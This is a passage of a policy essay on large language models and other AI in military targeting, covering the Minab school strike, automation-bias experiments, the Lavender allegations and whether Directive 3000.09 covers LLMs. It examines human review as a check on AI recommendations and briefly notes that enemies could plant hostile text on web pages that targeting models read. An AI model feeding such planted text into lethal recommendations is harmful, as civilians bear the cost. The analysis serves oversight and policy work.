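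| Staff working by hand | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| With software, same pace | 50 | 1% | 0.5 |
| With software, twice the pace | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| With software, ten times the pace | 500 | 1% | 5 |
| With software, fifty times the pace | 2,500 | 1% | 25 |

A more accurate system still causes more wrongful strikes if the pace of strikes rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls. The NGA official's figures imply a fiftyfold gain in speed. If staff used all of that speed to strike more targets, the error rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.04% to keep wrongful strikes at one a day.

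A defender of the software could fairly point out that speed doesn't add wrongful strikes if the number of targets is fixed. If US forces are going to strike 2,000 sites regardless, an error rate of 2% gives 40 wrongful strikes and a rate of 1% gives 20, however fast they work. Speed is therefore dangerous mainly when it lengthens the list of targets or shortens the checks. The reported decision to bypass the alerts about old data suggests that the checks, at least, did get shorter in Iran. More generally, Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London told the BBC, in an article on MyJoyOnline, that an emphasis on speed and scale leaves very little time to verify targets.

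The actual error rate in Iran is hard to estimate. According to the Miami Herald (2026), Cooper told the Senate in May that Minab was the only civilian casualty incident he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes. If that count is complete, the rate is about 0.007%. Even a very low rate of 0.1% would have produced about 14 wrongful strikes.

Cooper's figure counts only the incidents the command knew about, so it would miss any that nobody had traced to an American weapon. Cooper and his staff reviewed the 39 reported cases over one weekend. An armed force with few people looking for civilian harm will tend to find little of it, so the low figure is weak evidence of a low rate. The figure also counts errors rather than deaths, and one error in Minab killed at least 157 people.

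### The claim that AI can reduce civilian harm

Many supporters of military AI argue that it would have prevented the strike on the school. Albergotti points out that a closer look at satellite images, or just an internet search, could have revealed the school, and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Lawfare warns that AI can spread bad data at unprecedented speed, but argues that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm if its leaders commit to it.

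The argument is right about the mechanism. Software can easily compare thousands of sites with public maps, a task that is tedious for people. Suppose a list of 13,600 targets contains ten civilian sites by mistake, and an automatic check catches eight of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the correctly listed targets. Staff would have to review about 280 sites. At an hour each, seven people could do that in a week, which is very little work to prevent eight wrongful strikes.

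However, the benefit comes from the extra source of information. An LLM connected only to the official database would have repeated that the building was a naval facility. Albergotti's claim that AI would be unlikely to make this error holds only if the AI has access to the maps, the recent images or the analyst's note.

Since the strike, CENTCOM has worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir on dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM has also added more open-source intelligence. These changes address the right problem, but Maven still can't correct the official database, and an enemy can easily plant text on public web pages.

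Commanders reportedly bypassed the alerts that existed before Minab, so adding more may achieve little if a commander in a hurry can bypass those too. A stronger design would block the strike until a named officer had checked the site against recent images and recorded the reason for clearing it.

There is little measured evidence that AI works as a safeguard. Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 figures reported by Air Force Times. Those figures are old and concern image recognition, so they are weak evidence about the present platform or LLMs. Shabibi found that early American use of AI in Somalia did not demonstrably reduce civilian harm, but that finding is even older. The case for AI as a safeguard therefore rests mainly on errors that it could have caught.

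CENTCOM could measure this by adding a few hundred known schools and clinics to a practice target list, labeling them as military sites, and counting how many the staff remove with and without the new checks. A large difference would be much better evidence than any account of what might have happened in Minab.

The table compares the two kinds of system on their failures and on the properties that make those failures easier or harder to control.

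| | Narrow autonomous weapon | LLM used in targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | What its sensor can detect, within its range | Any target that its text or tools can affect |
| Predictability | High for written rules, lower for image classifiers | Repeatable if frozen, but sensitive to wording |
| What tests can establish | A failure rate in defined conditions | A failure rate on one bounded task |
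| Usual trigger | A harmless object that meets the criteria | Missing, old or hostile text, or a leading question |
| What operators notice | Often nothing until it fires, then the result at once | Fluent text, with the error perhaps hidden until after a strike |
| Spread of one fault | Every unit with the same software, one engagement at a time | Every answer that uses the same model, prompt or record |
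| Main limits on harm | Range, ammunition, operating mode, override | Source checks, record dates, tool permissions, human approval |

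## What human approval adds

A person can keep either kind of system from attacking the wrong target. The operator of a Phalanx in automatic mode is a supervisor who has to act to prevent an attack, so the gun may fire while the operator is distracted. An officer who receives an LLM's recommendation is a reviewer, and the recommended strike won't happen unless the officer approves it.

Review exposes people to a different mistake than supervision does, though it looks safer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of omission, when people fail to act because the automation gave no alert, from errors of commission, when they act on its wrong advice. A reviewer mainly risks an error of commission by approving a bad target, while a supervisor mainly risks failing to stop the gun.

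| | Supervisor of a gun in automatic mode | Reviewer of an LLM's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| If the person does nothing | The gun fires | No strike |
| What the person sees | Course and speed; a camera picture of slower targets | A label, a summary and a ranking; sometimes the sources |
| Time available | About 48 seconds from first track to first shot, for a missile at 1,100 km/h | Whatever the headquarters allows |
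| Independent check | Knowledge of friendly traffic nearby | Original images and reports, if the reviewer can open them |

A reviewer may have far more time than a supervisor and still be less able to catch an error, because the software that made the recommendation may also have produced the summary on the reviewer's screen.

### How long a reviewer has

At the pace of the first day in Iran, which Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) put at 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one person who reviewed every target without a break would have had 86,400 / 1,000, or about 86 seconds, for each. Nobody has reported that a single person did this. With more reviewers, the average is:

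minutes per target = reviewers × hours each works × 60 / targets

Twenty reviewers working 12 hours each would have 14.4 minutes for each of the 1,000 targets. Reviewing targets in advance helps even more. Suppose staff had fully reviewed 900 of them before the war and needed only five minutes to recheck each one on the day. The rechecks would take 75 of the team's 240 hours, leaving 165 hours for the 100 new targets.

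| Arrangement | Average time per target on the day |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 20 reviewers, 12 hours each | 14.4 minutes |
| 100 reviewers, 12 hours each | 72 minutes |
| 20 reviewers, 12 hours each, with 900 targets prepared earlier | 5 minutes for a prepared target, 99 minutes for a new one |

But parallel teams can't speed up a step that only one person may take. If a single commander has to approve all 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, that commander has 43 seconds for each, however many analysts worked on them, and must rely almost entirely on what the analysts wrote.

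Early preparation also has a weakness, because a target can change after staff have reviewed it, as the strike on the school in Minab showed. In the example, rechecking takes 75 hours, or about six people's shifts, so staff in a hurry may be tempted to skip it.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Extra time helps only if people use it to question the advice. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for excessive trust in automated advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so no single estimate of it will fit every headquarters.

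Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task. In each of ten rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right.

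Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the suggestion came from an AI, the predicted chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to rely on it than none. But a changed answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the suggestion was often right.

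In May 2025 Kahn and her colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by looking carefully at the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong AI suggestion in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets, or about one in twelve, and 18.2% for the comparison group.

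Both groups also failed to switch to a correct suggestion in about 45% of trials, which the researchers call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably much too high, because the 516 trials counted seem to include cadets whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to change. Each cadet had five easier rounds and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, so we would expect about 524 trials with advice in total, whether or not the first answer matched. People do sometimes reject good data, as the crew of the Vincennes did, but this experiment doesn't establish how often.

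The cadets' results are encouraging about training, but the task was easier than reviewing a target. Participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer often sees the recommendation first. The advice also came without the fluent argument an LLM would give for it.

A trial with physicians more closely resembles the officer's situation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to critically evaluate its output. In 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

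Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with the planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. That difference is an average over all six cases, so if the three cases with sound advice were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case and access to other references. The trial was small, but it gives good reason to doubt that expertise and that much time are enough to keep an officer from accepting a convincing error.

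A long run of good advice may make reviewers more likely to accept bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of scans rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A targeting system that has been right for weeks could have a similar effect on its reviewers.

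### Why an explanation may not help

An obvious remedy is to have the LLM explain its recommendation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Marusich works at the US Army's research laboratory. Participants used GPT-4o's predictions to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

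People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation, but they were no more accurate. A further analysis suggested that this was because explanations made people follow wrong predictions more often as well as right ones. An LLM can write a plausible reason for either, so a reviewer learns very little from seeing a reason.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found a similar imbalance in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). They selected questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two likeliest answers, each with a brief explanation. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

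The same study indicates a limit on what a reviewer can add. The model was wrong on about 31% of the main set of questions, but the model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the set. Even someone who knew exactly when to trust the people over the model would have corrected fewer than a third of its errors. The participants were members of the public. An analyst who knows the area and has separate intelligence should do better, but an officer who knows only the model's summary might not.

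### Reports and denials about Lavender

The best-known allegation of hasty review in a real war concerns Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military reportedly used to identify people to kill in Gaza. The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published the allegation in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). There is no public evidence that Lavender is an LLM, so the case is relevant to human approval in general.

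According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The army reportedly knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong, and that the system sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

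If those figures are right, one officer could approve 1,000 people in under six hours, about 100 of them wrongly identified. Checking a target's sex might catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but it wouldn't catch a man with no real link to a militant group. To catch that error, the officer would need the underlying intelligence, and looking at the same screen for longer would make little difference.

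The Israeli military (IDF) denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It says Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures call for an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

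Part of this dispute may come from comparing rules with practice, since directives can require an independent examination that some officers under pressure skip. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the claim that operators had only seconds for each review was likely incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. On that view, commanders made the main decision about risk before any individual review.

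Human Rights Watch (2024) separately found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully assess the claims without access to the systems. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous source, and the military's denial mostly describes what its rules require, so neither establishes what most officers did.

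### Final decisions in the Iran campaign

American officials have consistently said that humans decide. Adm. Brad Cooper said in March that humans make the final decisions, including what not to shoot and when to shoot, DefenseScoop reported. At a Pentagon briefing on April 16, he said, "Humans are always in the loop in this process," according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the company's agreement with the Pentagon also provides for human responsibility for the use of force, RTÉ reported.

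These statements may well be true, but they set a low standard. An officer makes the final decision whether he approves a target after five seconds or spends an hour reading every source. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's directive doesn't set a minimum review time either. David Petraeus, the retired general, believes a human made the final call on the strike in Minab. If he is right, human approval did not catch the error.

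Outsiders could judge much better what human approval adds if Central Command published how long reviewers typically spent on a target, how often they opened the original intelligence and how often they refused approval. It could do this without naming any target.

### What a reviewer needs

The first requirement is access to the evidence. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on an LLM, while links to sources helped them reject its wrong answers. Access also has to be easy. People defer more to AI when its output is harder to check, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. If an LLM writes that a launcher has visited a warehouse on four nights, the reviewer should be able to open the four dated images from that sentence.

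Having sources doesn't ensure that people read a model's answer critically. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In one, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, with 192 participants, some people first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate when the model was wrong, but had no overall advantage. A headquarters might therefore have the software present the best case that a building is civilian beside the case that it is military, at least for targets in towns.

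*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) groups the remedies for over-reliance into those that make people weigh the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. A platform could do the first by hiding the software's label until the reviewer has looked at the image and recorded an identification, and the second by displaying the model's error rate on similar reports. People respond to information about reliability, but a claim of reliability can mislead them if no testing supports it. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, although that description had no connection with whether the advice was right.

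A second reviewer helps only if that person can notice things the first one misses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and each reviewer catches half of the errors. If the two work from separate evidence and their misses are unrelated, five errors get through. If both read the same summary and miss the same errors, ten get through, and the second approval only makes the recommendations seem more certain.

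Separate observers can also agree and be wrong. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching, so Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that AI which compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but argues that it should inform such decisions and never make them. Besides catching errors, human approval makes a person answerable for the decision. Ramos immediately told the commander that he himself had made the decision and was responsible for it, and investigators can question an officer in a way that they can't question a model.

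Reviewers also need enough time, but a headquarters can't give every target an hour, and people may die if a launcher fires while staff are still checking it. It makes sense to spend more time on some targets than on others. The 20 reviewers in the example, with 240 hours between them, could spend six minutes on each of 800 isolated military sites and still have 48 minutes for each of 200 targets near civilians. A commander might accept a shorter review for a launcher about to fire, but a building that has stood for ten years will usually still be there tomorrow, so its review can take longer.

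Finally, reviewers must be free to refuse. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a memo to a superior, a tired officer will tend to approve. The platform should make both equally easy, treat an unanswered request as a refusal, and require any commander who overrules a refusal to record the reason. It should also log how often each reviewer refuses. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, the chance that 300 in a row are all correct is about 0.2%. A reviewer who has approved 300 in a row has therefore almost certainly approved some that were wrong.

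## Whether Directive 3000.09 covers language models

Directive 3000.09 clearly covers an LLM that selects targets and launches weapons at them. It probably doesn't cover an LLM in separate software that ranks targets for an officer, which is closer to how US forces appear to use these models now. Coverage depends mostly on what counts as a "weapon system", a term defined in another document.

### The 2012 policy and the 2023 revision

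Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 revision dropped the word "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so an AI agent can't be the operator who selects a target.

The revision changed the procedure more than the rules. It added a flow chart and created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a panel of Pentagon offices that advises on whether a weapon needs top-level approval. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that these additions made a vague review process usable without imposing major new limits. In its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), Human Rights Watch welcomed some extra design constraints but objected that key terms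 were still ambiguous.

The revised directive took effect on January 25, 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It doesn't mention language models or generative AI, though Lawfare cited ChatGPT at the time as an example of how fast the technology was moving. An official quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) expected AI to play "an increasing role" in weapons. Pentagon officials recognised that they would need to update their policy as the technology matured.

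### Human judgment

The Department of Defense directive's central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon. According to Just Security, American diplomats at the UN said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate.

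The Congressional Research Service explains that people can exercise judgment without manually controlling a weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it. For example, a crew might study an area, conclude that only enemy radars are transmitting there, and launch a radar-hunting munition. US policy doesn't ban such weapons, and the crew could satisfy the directive's requirement for human judgment even though nobody approves the munition's final dive.

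The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. The weapon's technology and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

A platform could make an LLM auditable by storing every prompt, source and answer. Making it explainable is much harder, because nobody can trace a ranking through the model's weights, and its written explanations are unreliable.

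### Testing and retesting

Section 3 of the directive requires realistic tests of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", a sensible requirement for LLMs, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data. Staff can edit an LLM's prompt in minutes, but the edit may not correct a fault, and retraining usually depends on the supplier.

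Changes made after a weapon's first full operational test require further testing to check that its safety features still work. The Congressional Research Service reads this requirement as covering changes that result from machine learning. A new version of an LLM inside a weapon would therefore need testing before troops used it.

One of the directive's testing clauses fits LLMs poorly. It refers to a "state transition matrix", a table of how a system can move from one operating state to another. For Phalanx, a table of the standby, manual and automatic modes would have nine entries. Nobody could write such a table for an LLM, because its behaviour depends on all the text in its prompt. Testers could instead list the states of the platform around it, such as whether the model may read reports, edit the target list or send orders to drones.

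### Senior review and its waiver

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

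Before development, the officials verify that the design allows human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that testing is planned. They also need a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check the test results, the operators' training and a full legal review. They must also confirm that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

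Any of these four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", which the directive doesn't define. A waiver lifts only the senior review, so the separate requirements for human judgment, testing and a legal review still apply. Human Rights Watch criticised the Pentagon for keeping the waiver in 2023. Congress has since required the department to report any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

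Outsiders can't easily check how the Pentagon interprets these rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson declined to discuss the review process for any particular weapon.

### What the directive excludes and exempts

An exclusion takes a system out of the directive entirely, while an exemption only spares a weapon the senior review.

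Paragraph 1.1.b excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, and "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The last exclusion, 1.1.b(7), matters most for LLMs.

The directive refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system". Editions from the 2010s defined the term as one or more weapons together with all the related equipment, services and people needed to make them self-sufficient. The radar and computer of a Phalanx clearly belong to its weapon system. The Maven Smart System is harder to classify because it helps staff direct many weapons, but a fighter or a rocket battery can work without it. This suggests Maven is not a weapon system, though a lawyer could argue the opposite because "all related equipment" is so broad.

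Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, against attacks that are very fast or involve many weapons at once. They may select only "materiel", which broadly means equipment.
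- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by selecting only materiel.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

The people responsible for an exempt weapon must still test it and obtain a legal review. Pentagon acquisition rules should also require them to document why it is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

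The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon, so some exempt weapons may be technically able to do more than the Pentagon intends. Just Security gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise targets and coordinate attacks. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. A drone intended only for that kind of use would be exempt. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify weapons outside the exemptions without senior approval, so a commander who later wanted the drones to choose their own targets would need that approval first.

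### Phalanx and the Harpy under the directive

Phalanx in automatic mode fits the exemption for local defence almost perfectly, because an operator supervises it, it protects a crewed ship, and it shoots at missiles that arrive within seconds. Its land version, C-RAM, fits the matching provision for bases. The exemption is less clear if a gun in automatic mode selects a speedboat, because the boat is equipment but has people aboard, and the directive doesn't address that case.

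If the US Army wanted to buy the Israeli Harpy, the munition would need a senior review, at least before fielding. The Harpy searches for a type of radar rather than one an operator has selected, so it is autonomous. It also attacks enemy air defences far from the people who launch it, so the exemptions for local defence don't apply.

The Army could reasonably object that a Harpy on a narrow enough search is semi-autonomous. The directive puts some homing munitions that lock on after launch in that category, provided their crews use tactics that make it likely the seeker will detect only targets an operator has selected. That might describe a Harpy searching only the field where scouts had just located one radar, but not one searching nine hours for any radar of the same type. Because the Harpy is built for that longer search, limiting a single mission would not remove the need for review.

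### An LLM that ranks targets

Suppose an LLM on a headquarters platform ranks 40 possible targets and an officer selects six. If the platform isn't a weapon system, paragraph 1.1.b(7) excludes it from the directive.

The best argument for coverage is that the glossary lists cuing targets to operators and "prioritizing selected targets" among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon system. The directive would apply to a tank's computer that suggested targets to its gunner. An LLM that suggests targets to a headquarters does similar work and may influence far more strikes. But the glossary lists functions that a weapon system may perform, and a program that performs one of them isn't necessarily a weapon system.

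Even if Directive 3000.09 covered language models, it would not require senior review when an officer selects the targets, because that arrangement would be semi-autonomous and therefore exempt. It would still require realistic tests, trained operators and auditable data. The auditable data requirement would be useful if, for example, an LLM's summary left out the date of an old record.

If the officer approves all 40 sites with one click, the list is arguably still a "discrete group of potential targets" that a person selected. An order to attack every missile launcher in a province would be different, because it names a type of target. The wording limits how general an order can be, but the broader rule on human judgment governs the quality of the officer's review.

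### An LLM that assigns weapons

Now suppose the officer has approved six sites, and the LLM decides which weapon should hit each one and when. If the LLM only sends proposals to crews, who decide what to do, it is still decision support and probably falls outside the directive. If it sends orders straight to armed drones, the model, the data link and the drones together look much more like one weapon system.

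That system would be semi-autonomous, because a person selected every target. The glossary allows software to control the "timing of when to fire". It doesn't mention the choice of weapon, but its list of permitted functions is open-ended. The system would therefore not need senior review.

Even after a target is approved, the choice of weapon can affect who dies. If the target is 60 metres from a clinic, a small missile might leave the clinic intact, while a large bomb might destroy it. The directive defines unintended engagements to include those that cause unacceptable harm to the surroundings, so a badly chosen weapon could cause one even if it hit the right target. Where the directive applies, testers would need to examine how the LLM chooses weapons.

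An operator's approval to attack one launcher does not extend to another. If the approved launcher drives away and the LLM sends the drone after a different one, no operator has selected the new target, so the system is acting autonomously in that attack.

### An LLM that selects and launches

Suppose an officer switches on an LLM that then reads incoming reports, picks a launcher from them and sends a drone to destroy it, with nobody approving the choice. Such a system meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system. Paragraph 1.1.b(7) could not plausibly exempt it, because the system includes armed drones.

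If software supplies a drone's target coordinates without a person selecting the target, the drone does not qualify as semi-autonomous, because the directive defines an operator as a person. Dividing the system into parts doesn't change this. A contractor might argue that the drone is semi-autonomous because it only flies to coordinates it receives, and that the LLM isn't a weapon because it only writes them, but a person still has to select the target.

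The directive also requires senior review when someone modifies an existing weapon to make it autonomous, unless an exemption applies, so it doesn't matter that the drone was in service before anyone connected it to the LLM. The directive's definition of "fielding" includes making a prototype available for operational use, but not using it in tests, exercises or experiments.

The directive's timing rules fit language models less well. For most projects, "formal development" begins after a preliminary design review, which is a check of the early design. Staff who add a drone tool to an LLM in an afternoon may never hold that review, so nothing would trigger the first senior approval. They would still need approval before operational use, but somebody would have to recognise that the new connection had created an autonomous weapon.

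As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to have put Claude or any other leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Scout AI's Fury demonstration showed that companies can already connect an AI model to a weapon.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Likely category | Senior review? |
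|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode, against missiles | Yes | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, because it is local defence |
| Harpy searching for a type of radar | Yes, if US forces acquire it | Autonomous | Yes |
| LLM ranks targets for an officer | Probably not, if it runs in separate software | Semi-autonomous, if the directive applies | No |
| LLM assigns weapons to approved targets | Probably, if it commands armed drones directly | Semi-autonomous | No |
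| LLM selects targets and launches drones | Yes | Autonomous | Yes, unless an exemption or waiver applies |

### Explicit, well-defined uses

Where the directive applies, it requires AI to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles. Under one of them, AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test it within those uses throughout its life.

Phalanx easily meets this requirement because it is used to shoot down a short list of threats. An LLM behind an open chat box does not meet it, because officers can give the model tasks it has not been tested on.

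The platform's builders could instead define the use by limiting the LLM to one job, such as choosing among sites that officers have already checked. Having the same model judge whether a building is a school would be a new use and would need its own test. On this reading, the clause can work for LLMs only if the department gives up much of their flexibility.

The January order to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts pushes in the other direction. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* treats the order as a sign that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The two policies don't strictly conflict, since a contract can permit a use that the department has not yet tested. But under a permissive contract, the department's own rules are the main limit keeping staff to tested uses.

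### When a changed model needs a new review

An autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved, so that the weapon falls outside the scope of that approval.

A new version of an LLM may have billions of changed weights but the same basic design, so the Pentagon could reasonably argue either that the algorithm is substantially different or that it is not.

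If every new version required review, a weapon that received a new model each month would need 24 reviews a year, two for each version, and three officials would have to approve each one. The Pentagon would probably either stop updating the model or find a way around the reviews. If new versions didn't require review unless the basic design changed, the weapon's behaviour could change a great deal without a senior official reviewing it. In the crisis simulations run by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4's average escalation score was less than half that of its predecessor.

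Judging a new version by what it does would be more sensible. Officials could state in the original approval that a new version may choose a different target in no more than 30 of 3,000 recorded cases, and may never choose a protected site. A version that broke either limit would need a new review. The directive leaves room for this because officials define the scope of their own approval. They would still need to add new cases regularly, since a model that behaves well on old cases can behave badly in a new kind of battle.

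Changing the prompt can give a model a new set of targets without changing its weights, as when staff replace "find missile launchers" with "find power stations". The directive's text covers this case, since a substantially different target set is enough to require review, but someone has to monitor the prompts to notice the change.

### Views on coverage

Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the automation-bias experiments, worked on the directive's 2023 revision as a Pentagon official. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he says its drafters wrote it to adapt to new technology. The definitions do adapt, because they depend on what people and weapons do, so they apply to an LLM that launches drones even though they don't mention LLMs. But software that isn't a weapon system falls outside the directive, however adaptable its definition of an autonomous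 weapon is.

Section 3 of Directive 3000.09 has requirements for weapons that contain AI. NOTUS reported that the directive doesn't cover the use of AI or set specific tests for it, which is too broad for those weapons but a fair description for AI that advises a headquarters.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that the Pentagon should treat targeting software itself as a weapon system. They note that the directive defines autonomy by function, but people still apply it mainly to drones and munitions. They think the decision to kill is moving into the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once. They cite Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions and battlefield software called Delta connects the drones.

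Their argument is strongest where one program controls many kinds of drone. Reviewing each drone separately could miss a fault in the program that selects targets for all of them. A review of the program itself would be much more likely to find it.

But their proposal has two versions, one much broader than the other. Their formal definition covers software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It would not cover an LLM that ranks targets for an officer, and the current directive arguably already covers an LLM that launches weapons. They also write that the directive should cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include the LLM that ranks targets, but it could also include software that schedules fuel deliveries to bombers. Requiring weapons tests for all such software would slow a lot of harmless work.

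Tan, writing in Just Security, prefers narrower changes and wants the Pentagon to specify how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be and explain where AI agents fit among its categories. Clearer rules on target groups would help with plain-language orders such as "clear the road", which might not identify particular targets. They would not settle whether the directive covers separate software that only makes recommendations. The Pentagon would also have to state when such software becomes part of a weapon system.

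Officials often answer concerns about coverage by pointing to human control. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive does not use the phrase "in the loop", and it sets out how officials can approve weapons that select targets without further human intervention. The Congressional Research Service says the requirement for human judgment does not mean that such weapons operate with a human in the loop.

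The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon. If so, the claim is correct, but it would also be true of a Harpy that searches for radars by itself for nine hours. Most people who hear "in the loop" probably imagine someone approving each target. The military may require that in practice, and its commanders say they do, but the directive doesn't guarantee it.

### The update ordered in June 2026

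The White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026. It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by September 3 and to review it every year after that. It also called for a classified annex to the memorandum by the same date.

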